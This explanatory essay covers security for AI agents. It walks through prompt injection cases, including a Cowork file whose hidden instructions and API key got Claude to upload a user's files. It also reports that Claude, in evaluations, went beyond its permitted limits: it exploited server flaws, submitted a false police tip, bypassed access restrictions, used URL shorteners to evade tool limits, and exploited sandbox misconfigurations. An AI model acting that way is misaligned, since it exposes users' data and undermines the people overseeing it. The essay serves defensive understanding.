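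Software can also act before the user has decided anything. Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's project to look it over and opens it with Claude Code, which asks whether she trusts the folder. According to Anthropic, the program used to read the project's settings file before it asked. That file could contain a hook, a command that runs automatically, so whoever wrote the settings could run code on her machine before she answered. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities of this general kind. Claude Code now waits for her answer before processing such files. She may still find the question hard to answer, since she may have opened the folder to find out whether she could trust it.

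Whoever runs a remote connector can change what it does at any time after a user approves it, whereas she can read the code of a tool on her own computer and keep a fixed version. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests trying those others on invented data first, which would reveal an obviously bad connector but not one whose owner changes it later.

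Even a connector that never changes can deliver text from anyone. A connector that reads GitHub, a site where programmers share code, may pass every security check and still load a project description with planted instructions. If the agent then sends private data out, the log contains only a successful, permitted request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this takes time and misses some attacks.

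A list of allowed websites can permit more than its author intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user selects. Its network filter had to allow Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. In May 2026 Anthropic described an attack that an outside party had reported. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Following the instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

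Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as permission to use every function at that address, including uploads, whereas it had thought of the entries as places Claude could contact. Its new filter also checks the key in each request and accepts only the one issued for that session. The old filter, like OpenAI's package proxy, let the confined program decide what to send. A user who allows a code-hosting site so that an agent can read documentation may also be letting the agent publish there.

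The same can happen with folders. An approved folder may contain a link to a file elsewhere on the disk. If the software checks only where the link is stored, and not where it leads, it will allow access to a file the user never meant to share.

### Limiting the environment instead of approving each action

At first, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but asked the user before the agent changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic noticed within weeks that users were tiring of the requests, so it added a sandbox. The agent can still read files, but it can change only those in its working folder and has no network access unless the user grants it. Within those limits, it mostly works without asking.

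The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts presumably concern actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, which most deserve the user's attention. Because the agent can still read many files, the network rule provides much of the protection for private ones, and each website the user allows weakens that protection.

Anthropic later added an automated approval system called auto mode. It catches 83% of overeager actions, so about one in six still gets through. Many of these may do little damage, so the figure is not a rate of harm. It also doesn't measure resistance to attack. In a test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try a hundred times.

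Those numbers are good, but unlike a detector, a sandbox applies the same rule to every command. Willison goes further and argues that a detector that sometimes fails is "not a useful security defense at all". That seems too strong when the detector is a second layer, since stopping five in six overeager actions is worthwhile, but it is about right for a user who would rely on the detector alone.

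A sandbox also suits people who can't judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic expects programmers, but not the office workers who use Cowork, to recognise a command that deletes files, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary and keeps login details outside the virtual machine. The user can let Claude only read a folder, read and change it, or change it without deleting anything. The owner of the photographs could choose the last option, although a program that can change files may still be able to overwrite them.

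The drawback is that nobody reads the individual steps any more. The agent can still ruin every file it has permission to change inside the sandbox, and its work eventually leaves the sandbox. Suppose an agent builds a booking site in a sealed folder without breaking any rules, and the site's owner then puts it online with a flaw that exposes her customers' addresses. Someone reading the code might have caught the flaw, which the sandbox could not have prevented.

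Isolation can also hide the agent from the people meant to watch it. Companies that considered using Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect the logs afterwards, but admits this is no substitute for live monitoring.

Companies also move these boundaries when they interfere with the product. In Cowork's first design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could make exceptions. But the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It judges the effect on security to be minimal, because the same limits still apply to the code. It also moved local connectors outside, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. That reasoning about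 security doesn't cover the connectors, and Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which ones to enable.

A tight sandbox probably prevents more damage while an agent works than a person who approves nearly everything. The case for the sandbox is weaker if the person was reading the prompts carefully, and weaker still if she stops reviewing the finished work because of it. With 84 fewer prompts to read, she could review the agent's changes thoroughly before using them. There seems to be no good measurement of how many users do this.

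### Where companies have taken access away

Some recent changes have instead reduced a chat window's access. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February as an optional setting for organisations with higher security needs, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting is meant to stop the last stage of a prompt injection attack, in which private data leaves the conversation.

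OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. The setting turns off agent mode and deep research (a feature that compiles long reports from many sources), and it stops users from giving network access to code that ChatGPT writes in its editor. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis and may not show images in its ordinary replies. The restriction on images makes sense because loading an image also sends out a request.

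Lockdown Mode doesn't turn ChatGPT back into a plain chat window:

- Memory stays on if the user had it on, and ChatGPT can still work with files she uploads.
- Planted instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still reach the model and spoil its answer.
- In workspaces that a company manages, administrators decide which connected apps remain available, and these may include apps that can change outside data.
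- The setting has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- On a personal account, the user can turn it off for a single chat from the message box.

The last point may matter most in practice, because a user who needs today's news can switch the protection off in a few seconds, then paste a confidential file into the same chat an hour later. Limiting the switch to one chat at least means her next conversation starts with the protection on.

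Stored pages are a sensible compromise, provided the store really is closed. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a web cache. That cache may have little in common with the one behind Lockdown Mode, but the incident is a reason to test whether a cache is closed rather than assume so from its name. OpenAI also began labeling some features that it leaves available, such as network access for Codex, as "Elevated Risk". It plans to remove each label once it judges the feature safe enough for general use. The labels inform users who are about to turn a feature on, but do little for anyone who turned it on months ago.

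Anthropic restricted its tests in October. Its paper *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one, to evade limits in its page-fetching tool.

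That same month, Fortune reported that one of the forms was a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. OpenAI had left form submission out of its 2023 browser to avoid risks of this kind. The URL shorteners show that a permitted tool can allow more than its rules suggest, even without an attacker. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Internet access is also no longer standard in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

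Anthropic's cyber evaluations now also include software that watches for escape attempts. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reported in August that its models had exploited various mistakes in how staff configured the sandboxes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

These restrictions apply to tests, while customers' agents have been gaining freedom. Anthropic published those findings in the same month that it made automated approval the default in Claude Code. The test restrictions and the new default are compatible because cyber tests use models without the normal safeguards and push them to keep trying. But a report that a company has taken its models offline may not apply to the model a customer uses in her browser.

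### Checking whether a chat is still only a chat

A user can find out most of what she needs from the settings menu and a few trials:

- Can the model learn the result of something without the user pasting it in? If it can report today's headlines or the output of a script it has just written, it has tools.
- Does a new conversation contain anything from an old one? If so, memory is on, and text from last month's documents may still influence the replies.
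- Which accounts, folders and apps does the settings page list, and does she remember approving each one?
- Has she, or an administrator, ever chosen "always allow"? What would that choice permit today?
- For every website or service that the model may contact, can it only read there, or can it also upload, post or send?
- If she does nothing after the reply appears, can anything outside the conversation change?
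- Has the provider updated the product since she last checked?
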